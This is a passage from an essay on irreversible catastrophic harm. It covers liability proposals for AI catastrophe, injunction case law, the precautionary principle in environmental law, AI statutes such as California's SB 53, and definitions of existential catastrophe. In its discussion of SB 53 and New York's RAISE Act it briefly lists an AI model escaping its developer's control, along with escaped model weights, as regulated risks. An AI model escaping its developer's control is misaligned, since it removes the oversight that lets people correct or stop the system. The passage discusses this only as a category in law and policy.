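Weil replies that the accidents don't have to happen, as long as developers expect that they probably will. Developers might respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. His formula partly discourages this. If a company cut the expected number of accidents from ten to one, the punitive award for that accident would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, so the company would save nothing on punitive damages. It would avoid them only by eliminating the small accidents completely. If warning accidents are unlikely, Weil thinks governments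 may need another tool, such as requiring approval before release, as they do for drugs.

Experts also disagree enormously about the probability of catastrophe, and a jury would have to choose a number. The economist Robin Hanson proposed an earlier version of the scheme with a fixed formula, in which damages depend on how many items the accident meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. The formula was meant to limit juries' discretion, but Weil finds it arbitrary and thinks juries would still have to use judgment on many of the items. He points out that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and have to do it before any system has failed. He also thinks juries' estimates needn't be accurate, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

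That last reply doesn't account for the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, which is also the most the company can pay. If half of all juries award nothing and half award $20 billion, the average award is correct, but the company pays only $5 billion on average. Random errors would therefore make the scheme too weak whenever the awards approach what a company can pay.

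Weil's main answer to companies that have too little money or don't fear catastrophe enough is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the system. This would give a more cautious party a say in whether to deploy. But an insurer would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim. It would charge only for the punitive damages it might owe after smaller accidents, so compulsory insurance fails in the same cases as punitive damages do.

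Several companies could also share the liability. Lawfare has published a proposal for "shared residual liability" among leading AI firms. But in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that joint liability among programmers, operators and companies would increase the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

US law is a further obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional limits discourage awards that are many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts can change the recklessness rule, but he is more hopeful about legislation, which could also warn developers before the first accident.

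In 2024, while California's legislature was considering a bill on frontier AI, the developer Anthropic wrote in favour of holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". Weil objected that nobody could hold a company responsible after extinction. He was still promoting his alternative in February 2026. Harvard Law School's notice for his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists the proposal's main parts as strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

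### Nuclear caps and public backing

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of nuclear operators in the United States and required them to insure up to the cap, so in effect the public bears any loss beyond it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested the act as a possible model for AI.

A cap close to what an operator could pay anyway doesn't weaken deterrence much, and victims benefit from having insurance in place. But Weil argues that this model of capped, insured liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, and he wants liability to prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can rely on safety rules above the cap, but nobody yet knows how to write such rules for arbitrarily capable AI.

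A government can pay for much larger disasters than an insurer can, because it can tax a whole country for decades, but only if most taxpayers survive.

### Hedging against AI with AI stocks

People can also try to protect themselves by buying assets that would gain value if AI made them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this protection for lost income and consumption, not for accident damages. (AI agents wrote the paper from Chen's outline, apart from a preface and most of an appendix.) In the paper's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total output by half but also halves ordinary households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. Shares in AI companies pay more then, which makes them a partial hedge. Households can't hedge fully because founders and early investors own much of the AI capital and don't sell it to the public.

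If such an advance has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, investors pay 26.5 times annual dividends for AI stocks and 13.3 times for other stocks. If a fifth of such advances would cause extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. AI stocks pay nothing after extinction, so they are worth less as a hedge when extinction accounts for more of the danger.

Government transfers can replace some of the missing insurance. In a more extreme example, output rises tenfold but households' consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave households with three and a half times their original consumption, even if 27 percent of the money were wasted. Neither the shares nor the transfers can protect households against extinction.

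## Irreparable harm in the courts

Damages and insurance compensate people for harm after it happens. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders someone not to cause the harm. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks a fine or prison.

American courts have long said that money is the normal remedy and that a plaintiff who wants an injunction must show why money would be inadequate. According to Rendleman, in *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction*, an injury is irreparable by money if it "cannot be measured, compensated, restored, or repaired". Suppose two neighbours claim the same strip of land, and one is about to fell a 300-year-old oak on it. The other could sue him and collect the tree's price, but she couldn't use the money to buy another like it, as she could if he had taken a stack of planks.

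Irreparable harm is a wider category than irreversible or non-compensable harm. If a rival copies a shop's name and draws away its customers, some sum of money would probably make up for the loss. But a court may still call the loss irreparable if nobody can work out the amount.

Harm can be irreparable because lawsuits are slow. Suppose two neighbours both claim a strip of land, and one plans to cut down an oak on it a year before the trial. If the other neighbour wins, it will be too late to save the tree. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction to keep the oak standing until the trial, but she has to decide before hearing all the evidence and may protect the wrong neighbour. At this stage, irreparable harm means harm that would happen before the final judgment and that the judgment couldn't put right.

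### Whales and submarines

The US Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California, in which sailors would use sonar to find submarines. Environmental groups sued because the sonar might injure whales and dolphins, and because the Navy hadn't prepared a full environmental impact statement. A district court imposed six restrictions, and the Navy contested two of them. One required it to turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, rather than the 200 yards the Navy had set for itself. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75 percent in water conditions that help submarines hide.

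The case reached the Supreme Court, where Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, set out four things that a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction:

- she is likely to win the case;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours her;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

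The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case needs to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts thought this too lenient for what he called an extraordinary remedy.

The stricter wording didn't decide the case. The district court had found a "near certainty" of irreparable harm, and the Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 behavioural disturbances. The Navy replied that in 40 years of sonar training there, nobody had documented an injury. Roberts reasoned that even if the harm was irreparable, the Navy's interests outweighed it, and he didn't consider the question close. The plaintiffs might lose some of the animals they studied and observed, but a poorly trained force would endanger the whole fleet.

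In this comparison, the whales matter only because people watch, study and photograph them. A test based on harm to the plaintiff can easily understate a loss that falls mainly on others. The public interest requirement could correct for this, but here Roberts thought it favoured the Navy.

The Navy also had an argument from irreversibility. The appeals court had said that the Navy could return to court if the restrictions actually stopped it from training enough sailors, but Roberts answered that "by then it may be too late."

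Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, wanted to keep the traditional "sliding scale", under which a very strong legal case can make up for a lower likelihood of harm. She pointed out that 436 of the predicted injuries were to a kind of beaked whale that may number only 1,121 off the west coast. She noted that the Navy would finish its impact statement a month after the last exercise, too late to affect any of the exercises.

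The requirement that harm be likely is awkward for rare disasters. Suppose dredging a bay is certain to deprive a biologist of one season of observations that she can never repeat, while a new factory has a 5 percent chance of wiping out the last colony of a seabird. Under a literal reading of Roberts's test, the biologist meets the second requirement and the seabird's defenders do not, even if their expected loss is far greater. Ginsburg's scale might not help them, because it adjusts for the strength of the legal case, not the size of the harm.

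The requirement is still reasonable, because almost any project might do permanent damage and injunctions do harm too, so a judge who acted on mere possibilities could stop nearly anything. But a fixed threshold of likelihood seems poorly suited to catastrophic risk, where the worst outcomes are often unlikely. Roberts left a little room for more caution in other cases when he remarked that the Navy's training was not a new activity with completely unknown effects.

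### Oil exploration off Alaska

Some courts once made environmental injunctions much easier to get. In the 1980s the federal appeals court for the western states presumed irreparable damage whenever an agency failed to thoroughly evaluate a project's environmental impact. It applied this presumption when two Alaska Native villages and a Native organization tried to stop oil exploration in the Bering Sea. They argued that the government hadn't followed the required procedure for protecting the hunting and fishing they depended on.

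The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987) ended the presumption. Justice Byron White accepted that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and is often permanent or long-lasting. If such an injury is likely enough, he wrote, the balance of harms will usually favour an injunction. But the district court had found that exploration wouldn't significantly restrict hunting and fishing, and the government still had to approve any later oil production. An injunction would also have permanently cost the companies the approximately $70 million they had committed to that summer's exploration.

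Money could have compensated the companies for their loss, but apparently nobody was going to pay them. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore treated an ordinary financial loss as unrecoverable and weighed it against an improbable environmental harm.

Sunstein notes that the Court never explained why money can seldom remedy environmental injury, and he thinks it was implicitly recognizing that people don't value nature and money in the same way. He interprets the old presumption as a version of his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Even the courts that used the presumption made an exception where the injunction itself would cause irreparable environmental harm. For example, an order closing a logging road might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

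Congress can tell courts not to balance at all. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a district court had to stop completion of the Tellico Dam to save the snail darter, an endangered fish. The Endangered Species Act flatly prohibited destroying the fish's critical habitat, and everyone agreed that the dam would destroy it. White distinguished the Alaskan case because its statute contained no such prohibition. The stricter rule therefore came from the statute, even though the snail darter's extinction would have been permanent.

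### A causeway that engineers could remove

Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, 940 acres of undeveloped land, and connect the island to the mainland by a causeway. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the environmental impact statement exaggerated the need for the terminal and neglected less harmful alternatives. The district court refused a preliminary injunction because, if the Sierra Club later won, workers could remove the causeway and restore the habitat.

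Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, was then an appeals judge. Breyer (1989), in *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, objected that this overlooked how people behave once a project is under way. Officials, suppliers and workers become committed to it, and new residents and businesses may lobby to keep it. He called this the difficulty of stopping "a bureaucratic steam roller". (Removing the causeway would also mean destroying and reseeding the clam beds a second time.)

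The court's limited powers made the problem worse. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental harm but doesn't forbid them to cause it. If the Sierra Club won with the causeway half built, a judge could order officials to produce and consider a better study, but not to choose another site. By contrast, the Alaskan statute limited what officials could decide, so a court could force them to change their decision later. Breyer concluded that growing commitment to a project could be irreparable harm under the first law in a way it wasn't under the second.

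Reversibility depends partly on whether anyone will have both the power and the will to reverse the decision. The valley example assumed a fixed restoration cost and a planner who could be trusted to restore the valley whenever that was worthwhile. On Sears Island, restoration might have been politically impossible even if the engineering was affordable.

Breyer described the harm as the *added risk* to the environment when officials decide without proper information. If the factory opens, the seabird colony is certain to be exposed to a 5 percent chance of being lost, even though the loss itself is unlikely. Courts that accept exposure to risk as a harm can consider rare disasters while still requiring that harm be likely. They would also need to ask how serious the risk is, since every project creates some.

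Breyer didn't think such harm automatically justified an injunction, and he sent the case back for the district court to reconsider. The court granted the injunction in May 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's entry *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). In the sonar case almost twenty years later, Breyer agreed with the majority that the evidence didn't support the two restrictions, but he would have kept modified versions of them until the Navy finished its impact statement.

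Brooks (2023) argues that option value should be part of the test for all preliminary remedies. In his view, a preliminary hearing is distinctive because the court will get to reconsider its decision, so it should weigh how well each choice preserves its ability to do so. In the dispute over the strip of land, this favours protecting the oak, since the court can allow the felling next year but can't undo it. If a year's delay would bankrupt the other neighbour, though, the injunction might also cause harm that the court could not undo.

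### Laycock's obituary for the rule

In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule*, the legal scholar Douglas Laycock (1991) surveyed more than 1,400 cases and concluded that the rule almost never affects the result. A judge who wants to grant an injunction can nearly always find that money is inadequate, because money rarely replaces exactly what the plaintiff would lose. When judges refuse, Laycock thinks they really do so for other reasons, such as the burden on the defendant. The sonar case fits this account well, since the Navy's interests would have defeated the claim even if the harm was irreparable.

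Samuel Bray (2015) gives the best reply in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*. He identifies eleven Supreme Court cases since 1999 that treat injunctions and similar remedies as exceptional and reinforce the requirement that money be an inadequate remedy. One of them, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), required a patent holder to show irreparable injury before getting a permanent injunction, even after winning at trial. Bray concedes that the Court's account of the history of these remedies is artificial, but he thinks it works well enough for deciding cases.

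The requirement to show irreparable harm sometimes seems to change the outcome of a case, though the Court's insistence on it doesn't prove that it does. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases*, a law firm's note on a 2010 case about a genetically engineered crop, attributes the plaintiffs' defeat largely to their failure to show irreparable injury. DiSarro (2013) defends the requirement and doubts that presuming irreparable harm would save courts much time.

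Laycock's argument is strongest for injunctions issued at the end of a case, and he treats preliminary injunctions separately. Before trial, irreparability clearly matters, because a judge has little reason to act on incomplete evidence if a later judgment could repair the harm. Once a plaintiff shows that a later judgment couldn't repair it, the judge still has to consider how likely the harm is and what burdens preventing it would impose.

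### International courts

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can order provisional measures while a case is pending. The court must appear to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed must be plausible, and the measures requested must protect those rights. The request must also be urgent, meaning that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights before the final decision. The court does not balance hardships as a separate step, as was done in the sonar case.

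In 2006 Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on its side of a shared river. The court refused because it saw no imminent threat of irreparable damage. It added that Uruguay was building at its own risk, since a final judgment could require it to dismantle the mills. Breyer would probably have questioned whether anyone would tear down a working mill. In 2010 the court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and consult Argentina, but it didn't order Uruguay to remove the mill that was operating by then.

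A more recent order concerns Essequibo, a large territory that Guyana governs and Venezuela claims. In May 2025 the court ordered Venezuela not to hold elections there while the case was pending. The fear was that Guyana would lose control of the territory and that a later judgment might be unable to restore it in practice. Venezuela, which rejects the court's jurisdiction in the dispute, still elected a governor for the territory later that month.

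The European Court of Human Rights issues similar orders under Rule 39 of its rules of court, mostly to stop governments from deporting or extraditing people. Since 2024 the rule has referred to an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a right that, by its nature, would not allow "reparation, restoration or adequate compensation". This wording covers both irreversible and non-compensable harm.

Competing interests count for much less when the threatened harm is torture. The court treats the right not to be tortured as absolute, so a government can't justify a deportation by showing that the person is dangerous or expensive to keep. The applicant still has to show a real risk of torture, not just a remote possibility. As in the snail darter case, the refusal to weigh competing interests comes from the particular protection at stake rather than from Rule 39, which also applies to other rights.

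In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights used Rule 39 to stop the United Kingdom from putting an Iraqi asylum seeker on a flight to Rwanda due to leave the same evening. English judges had declined to block his removal while his legal challenge was pending. The European court noted that Rwanda was outside the European human rights system and that the man would have no legally enforceable way to return to Britain if he won his case. Seventeen months later, the UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because people sent to Rwanda would face a real risk of being returned to countries where they could be mistreated.

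## "Serious or irreversible damage" as a legal trigger for precaution

An American plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction has to show that irreparable harm is likely. Many environmental treaties and planning laws set a lower threshold and call for precaution when there is a *threat* of "serious or irreversible damage", even if scientists are unsure whether the damage will occur.

The idea of precaution is older than the phrase "serious or irreversible damage". *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017) traces it to West Germany, where environmental law expressly included a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or precautionary principle, by 1976. Authorities were supposed to detect dangers early and, where appropriate, act before the science was settled. The principle spread through international agreements in the 1980s. In 1990, ministers meeting in Bergen, Norway, tied it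 to threats of serious or irreversible damage.

### Principle 15 and the climate convention

The best-known version of this trigger is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a non-binding text that governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Principle 15 asks states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it asks them not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

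Principle 15 rules out one excuse for delay, which is much weaker than imposing a duty to act. Suppose solvent from a landfill may be seeping towards a town's aquifer. If the threat is serious or irreversible, officials can't defend doing nothing on the ground that the seepage is unproven. They can still argue that the money would do more good elsewhere.

The measures must also be cost-effective, a limit the Bergen ministers had not included. Cost-effective usually means that nothing cheaper would achieve the same result. If lining the landfill for $2 million would protect the aquifer just as well as moving the landfill for $9 million, only the lining qualifies. This test doesn't show whether protecting the aquifer is worth $2 million. On a broader reading, the benefits must also exceed the cost, which brings Principle 15 close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

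At the same conference, governments opened the UN climate convention for signature. Article 3(3), in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, has the same trigger but begins by stating that the parties "should take precautionary measures" against climate change. It makes cost-effectiveness a factor to take into account, so that the world gets the benefits at the lowest possible cost. The article calls for action more firmly than Principle 15, though it uses "should" where Principle 15 uses "shall".

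Both texts are in tension with the economics of keeping options open. If the only way to protect a coast is to build a sea wall that would destroy a salt marsh, uncertainty about the flooding may be a very good reason to wait for better evidence. Read literally, Principle 15 forbids officials to give that reason. They could count the lost chance to learn as one of the wall's costs, in which case building it now might not be cost-effective, but neither text requires this.

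### The effect of "or"

The wording "serious or irreversible damage" means that either condition is enough to trigger precaution. A flood that ruins a town's houses is serious even if people rebuild them, and the loss of a frog species is irreversible even if few people notice.

Read literally, "serious or irreversible damage" covers every serious threat, so the word "irreversible" makes a difference only when the damage would be permanent but not serious, such as the filling of a local pond. It adds nothing for catastrophes, since a disaster that kills half of humanity and one that kills everyone are both serious. Sunstein suggests almost the opposite, that irreversibility amplifies losses that already matter.

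The "or" in "serious or irreversible damage" is useful because people often know that a loss would be permanent before they know how much it would matter. Botanists may be sure that a quarry would destroy the only known population of a plant, but have no idea whether the plant has any medical use. The "or" lets them call for precaution without first proving that the loss would be grave. It also covers permanent but minor losses, such as the loss of a pond, so somebody has to keep the response to those modest.

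### A phone mast in Sydney

Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court in New South Wales, set out a procedure for applying the phrase "serious or irreversible damage" in *Telstra v. Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). The telecommunications company Telstra wanted to build a mobile phone base station at a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor coverage. Residents feared that electromagnetic energy from the station would harm their health, and the council refused permission.

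In *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, a note on the case, Bateman and Cashmere (2006) explain that the principle applies only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. The threat must be supported by objective scientific evidence, so public fear alone isn't enough.

Preston assessed seriousness and irreversibility together, using a single list of factors that includes how far the damage would spread, how long it would last and how much people value what is under threat. The list also includes whether the damage can be reversed, and the time, difficulty and expense of reversing it. A judge using the list therefore has to consider the time and cost that many scientific definitions leave out, although the list mixes these facts with judgments of value. The pond is also less of a problem under this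 approach, because permanence is only one factor among several.

If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it doesn't exist or is negligible. The seabird's defenders might fail the American injunction test, but here, if they had credible but disputed scientific evidence of the threat, the factory's owner would have to answer it.

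The owner might still get permission. Preston rejected the aim of eliminating all risk and required precautions in proportion to how serious and irreversible the threat was. A developer might have to leave a margin for error, or build in small steps and monitor the results, much as the planner could try out a tenth of her valley. At this stage irreversibility can matter for large harms as well as small ones, although Preston gave no formula for weighing it.

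He also wanted more precaution where a threat was more uncertain. This makes better sense if "uncertain" means that nobody can say how probable the harm is, which is common with new technology. It would be odd if "uncertain" meant improbable, because an improbable harm normally calls for less precaution.

None of this helped the residents, because they and the council called no experts of their own and didn't contest the evidence that the emissions would be well within the national safety standard. Without a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the burden of proof did not shift. ECOLEX's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Hornsby Shire Council* records that the court upheld Telstra's appeal and granted consent with conditions.

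Later that year the same trigger came up in *Gray v Minister for Planning and Others* (2006), a New South Wales Land and Environment Court case about a proposed coal mine. This time the threat was global warming and "possibly permanent climatic change". Justice Nicola Pain ruled that a planning official had failed to consider the precautionary principle when accepting an environmental assessment that left out the emissions from burning the mine's coal. The state government still approved the mine the following year.

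Australia's federal environmental statute has much the same trigger, without the words "cost-effective". According to the law firm Maddocks, two Federal Court judges have since interpreted the federal principle more restrictively than usual. There is a fair argument for restraint, because the statutory wording only rules out an excuse for delay, while the much stronger rule that shifts the burden comes from judges.

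### Disclosure in the United States

The US National Environmental Policy Act attaches a weaker consequence to irreversibility. Before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must write a detailed statement that covers, among other things, "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources the action would involve. Congress narrowed this requirement to *federal* resources in 2023. Agencies commonly use "irreversible" for losses such as mined ore or an extinct species, and "irretrievable" for what people forgo while a resource is used for something else, such as the timber that can't grow where a road runs.

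An agency that has properly disclosed a permanent loss is still allowed to cause it. Sunstein's principle would also require the agency to consider paying something to avoid the loss.

The idea of an irreversible commitment also helps courts decide when an agency must finish its environmental study. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. Once the government sold some of these leases, it could regulate drilling but no longer forbid it entirely. The court required a full environmental study before those leases were sold, because the sale was the irreversible step, even though drilling might not start for years. Selling the other leases didn't yet commit the land, because the government could still refuse to let companies use the surface.

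### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. These opinions aren't binding, but they carry a good deal of authority. The court found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, even apart from the climate treaties. They must act with due diligence, which means they must do what they reasonably can but don't have to guarantee success.

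The court quoted Principle 15 and treated precaution as part of due diligence. It agreed with an earlier opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This goes further than the Rio Declaration, because a state that ignores an uncertain threat may now be breaking a binding rule. The court was still somewhat guarded, referring to the "precautionary approach or principle, where applicable" and describing it as a guide to how much diligence a state owes.

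But the duty depends on a risk of *significant* harm, and the court assesses that risk by combining probability with severity. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state has to do. The court doesn't treat irreversibility as a separate factor in this test, but mentions it when quoting Principle 15 and when discussing fairness between generations, where it cites the IPCC's finding that many changes will be irreversible for centuries or millennia. States and courts can use fairness between generations to interpret existing duties, but not to override them.

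The court hardly needed precaution to reach its conclusions on climate change, since it considered the risk from greenhouse gases "indisputably established". A harder problem is how much temporary damage states may accept. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the court didn't examine the possible pathways to the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5°C, including those with "overshoot", where temperatures rise above the limit and come down later. Whether overshoot is acceptable depends heavily on which losses would be reversed when temperatures fell. Melted ice sheets and extinct species would not come back on any timescale that matters to people now alive, so an account of irreversibility would have been especially useful.

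The court applied the ordinary rules on remedies for wrongful acts. A state may have to restore what it damaged, for example by repairing an ecosystem, or pay compensation if restoration is impossible. If neither can make up for the injury, it may owe something like a formal apology.

### Grave harm in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses the word "irreversible", but joins it to "serious" with "and". Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. If an AI system blacked out a region for three weeks before engineers restored the power, the blackout would seem to fall outside this clause, however serious it was. It would still be a serious incident if it led to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, since the definition lists these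 separately and doesn't require them to be irreversible.

Principle 15 concerns threats, while this definition concerns harm that has already occurred. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and up to ten if someone has died. For an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, they have only two days after becoming aware of it. But two days into a blackout, nobody may know whether the damage is reversible. Although a cautious company would report it anyway, a less cautious one could wait until its engineers had given up on repairing the damage.

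The act also makes reversibility a criterion for adding new uses to its list of high-risk systems, but it treats no adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Even a broken wrist that heals in three months would count against a system. This avoids arguments about recovery times, but the criterion then can't separate temporary injuries from permanent ones.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", by numerical thresholds, with no criterion of "serious or irreversible damage". The developer's model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as helping someone make a biological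 weapon or escaping the developer's control. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several exclusions, including losses in share value.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, again caused by particular kinds of conduct. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

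Death is irreversible, so these definitions count one kind of permanent loss. Otherwise permanence makes no difference to them. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of warehouse stock, the damage would be large enough for California's definition even if insurers replaced everything within a year. If the attack instead permanently erased a national archive worth $50 million, the damage would be too small. The extinction of a wild species or an irreversible seizure of political power that killed few people would barely count as property damage. The definitions also treat an accident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills everyone, because both exceed the threshold.

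There are decent reasons for counting deaths and dollars. They are easier to establish than irreversibility, and a developer needs to know what it has to plan for. The law's consequences are also limited. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up a system for reporting incidents. This is closer to American environmental disclosure than to Preston's shifted burden. A disclosure threshold doesn't have to rank the disasters above it, so failing to single out extinction does little harm. Leaving out permanent losses that fall below the threshold is harder to defend.

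It also affects incident reporting. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. But once copies have spread, the developer cannot reliably recover them, even if no one has been hurt yet. New York's June 2025 text covered stolen or escaped weights as soon as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

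## Collapse, recovery and degrees of irreversibility

A disaster that killed half of humanity and one that killed everyone would both meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, but people could rebuild only after the first.

Even when a society recovers completely from a catastrophe, the deaths remain irreversible. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and the population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. Calling the plague a recoverable catastrophe describes only what happened to Europe as a whole, and doesn't make any of the deaths less bad for the person who died.

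### What has to come back

To say that Europe recovered from the Black Death, we have to specify what returned, how fully, how soon and who lost out. Its kingdoms and universities mostly survived, but its population took generations to recover. In England, the shortage of workers reduced landlords' incomes and eventually raised surviving labourers' earnings above their grandparents'. Mobs who blamed Jews for the plague destroyed many Jewish communities, and later growth in Europe's total population didn't make up for that.

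Surviving records affect which losses people notice. *The people's history of collapse* points out that we usually study collapse through what was left behind by emperors, nobles and the literate classes, who had the most to lose. Roman's *Theories and Models* reports that Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By that definition, peasants who stop paying taxes to a fallen empire are living through a collapse even if they eat better afterwards.

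Estimates of recovery time also depend on the target. *How long until recovery after collapse* divides the route to modern society into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to pre-industrial society, and then to industry. Survivors would have to repeat only the last stage if they could still run a pre-industrial society, but all three if they had forgotten how to farm. "Industrial society" could mean today's technology, today's incomes, or any society that is advancing again.

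In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a fairly undemanding standard for recovery. They count humanity as recovered if people regain the capacities they need for a viable future, even if they don't recreate present institutions or technologies. A world of 500 million people with railways and vaccines but no microchips might qualify.

### From local disaster to extinction

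After a local disaster such as a flood, people outside the area can send food and builders. In a global catastrophe there may be no unaffected region to help, but governments, farms and power stations may keep working. In a recoverable collapse these institutions and services stop working, and survivors later rebuild them. In an unrecoverable collapse people live on but never rebuild, and after extinction nobody is left to rebuild.

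The philosopher Nick Bostrom put such events on a larger map in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He classified risks by scope, from a single person to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to crushing. Existential risks are at the far end of both scales. He then divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- humanity goes extinct before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the most control over nature that any civilization could achieve;
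- humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
- humanity reaches maturity in a form that is hopelessly flawed;
- humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

The second class includes unrecoverable collapse, endlessly repeated collapse and a permanent plateau without collapse. Toby Ord's simpler classification in *The Precipice* (2020) consists of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A permanent dystopia is hard to place on a scale of destruction, because its factories and power stations may work well.

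Sienicki and Sienicki note that a collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable. If survivors rebuild after 400 years, the collapse was irreversible over a hundred-year horizon, but it wasn't existential. Two collapses that kill the same number of people may also end differently if only one leaves survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild.

### Where the definitions disagree

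Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares this approach with three others.

The simplest alternative is to count only extinction. The extinction must be *premature*, since humanity's eventual end is physically inevitable, and Greaves would not count humans evolving into a different intelligent species. Even with these qualifications, the definition leaves out a nuclear war that permanently reduces a small surviving population to subsistence.

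A broader definition of existential catastrophe includes any event that causes humanity's future to lose a large fraction of its value. On this view, nobody can be sure at the time whether a collapse is existential, because survivors might yet rebuild. If someone helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of unpredictable accidents, this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger also seems to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, since it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers.

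A third definition avoids that result by using *expected* value. An event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, perhaps 50 percent or 90 percent. Suppose the future is worth 100 if civilization continues or recovers and 0 otherwise. A collapse with a 30 percent chance of recovery reduces the expected value from 100 to 30. This 70 percent loss makes the collapse an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent.

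The definition in terms of potential depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, even a tiny chance of recovery preserves it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until extinction but has about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so on this reading no existential catastrophe has occurred. She thinks this is wrong, and I find it hard to see how anyone could accept it.

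 If "potential" instead takes account of how likely each future is, Greaves argues, the definition becomes equivalent to the one based on expected value.

Expected value raises a further problem about timing. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world. Most people still hope to overthrow it, but its inner circle knows that its AI technology makes this impossible. If everyone else learns the truth years later, their estimate of the future's value drops sharply. Greaves would rather date the catastrophe to the takeover, because the discovery doesn't make anything worse. She therefore tentatively prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what people would infer from learning of it.

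None of the definitions based on value strictly requires permanence. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, even though most of the future is unaffected. She suggests we might add a permanence condition to exclude such cases, mainly to focus attention on the dangers people actually face. This practical reason doesn't support the idea that permanence makes a loss worse than its size alone would.

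The choice of definition often matters less for decisions than for labels. The collapse in the numerical example has a 70 percent chance of being existential if the definition requires actual permanence, and is certainly existential if the definition uses expected value with a threshold of 50 percent. Either way, it destroys 70 percent of the expected value of the future, so people have the same reason to prevent it.

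### Would survivors rebuild?

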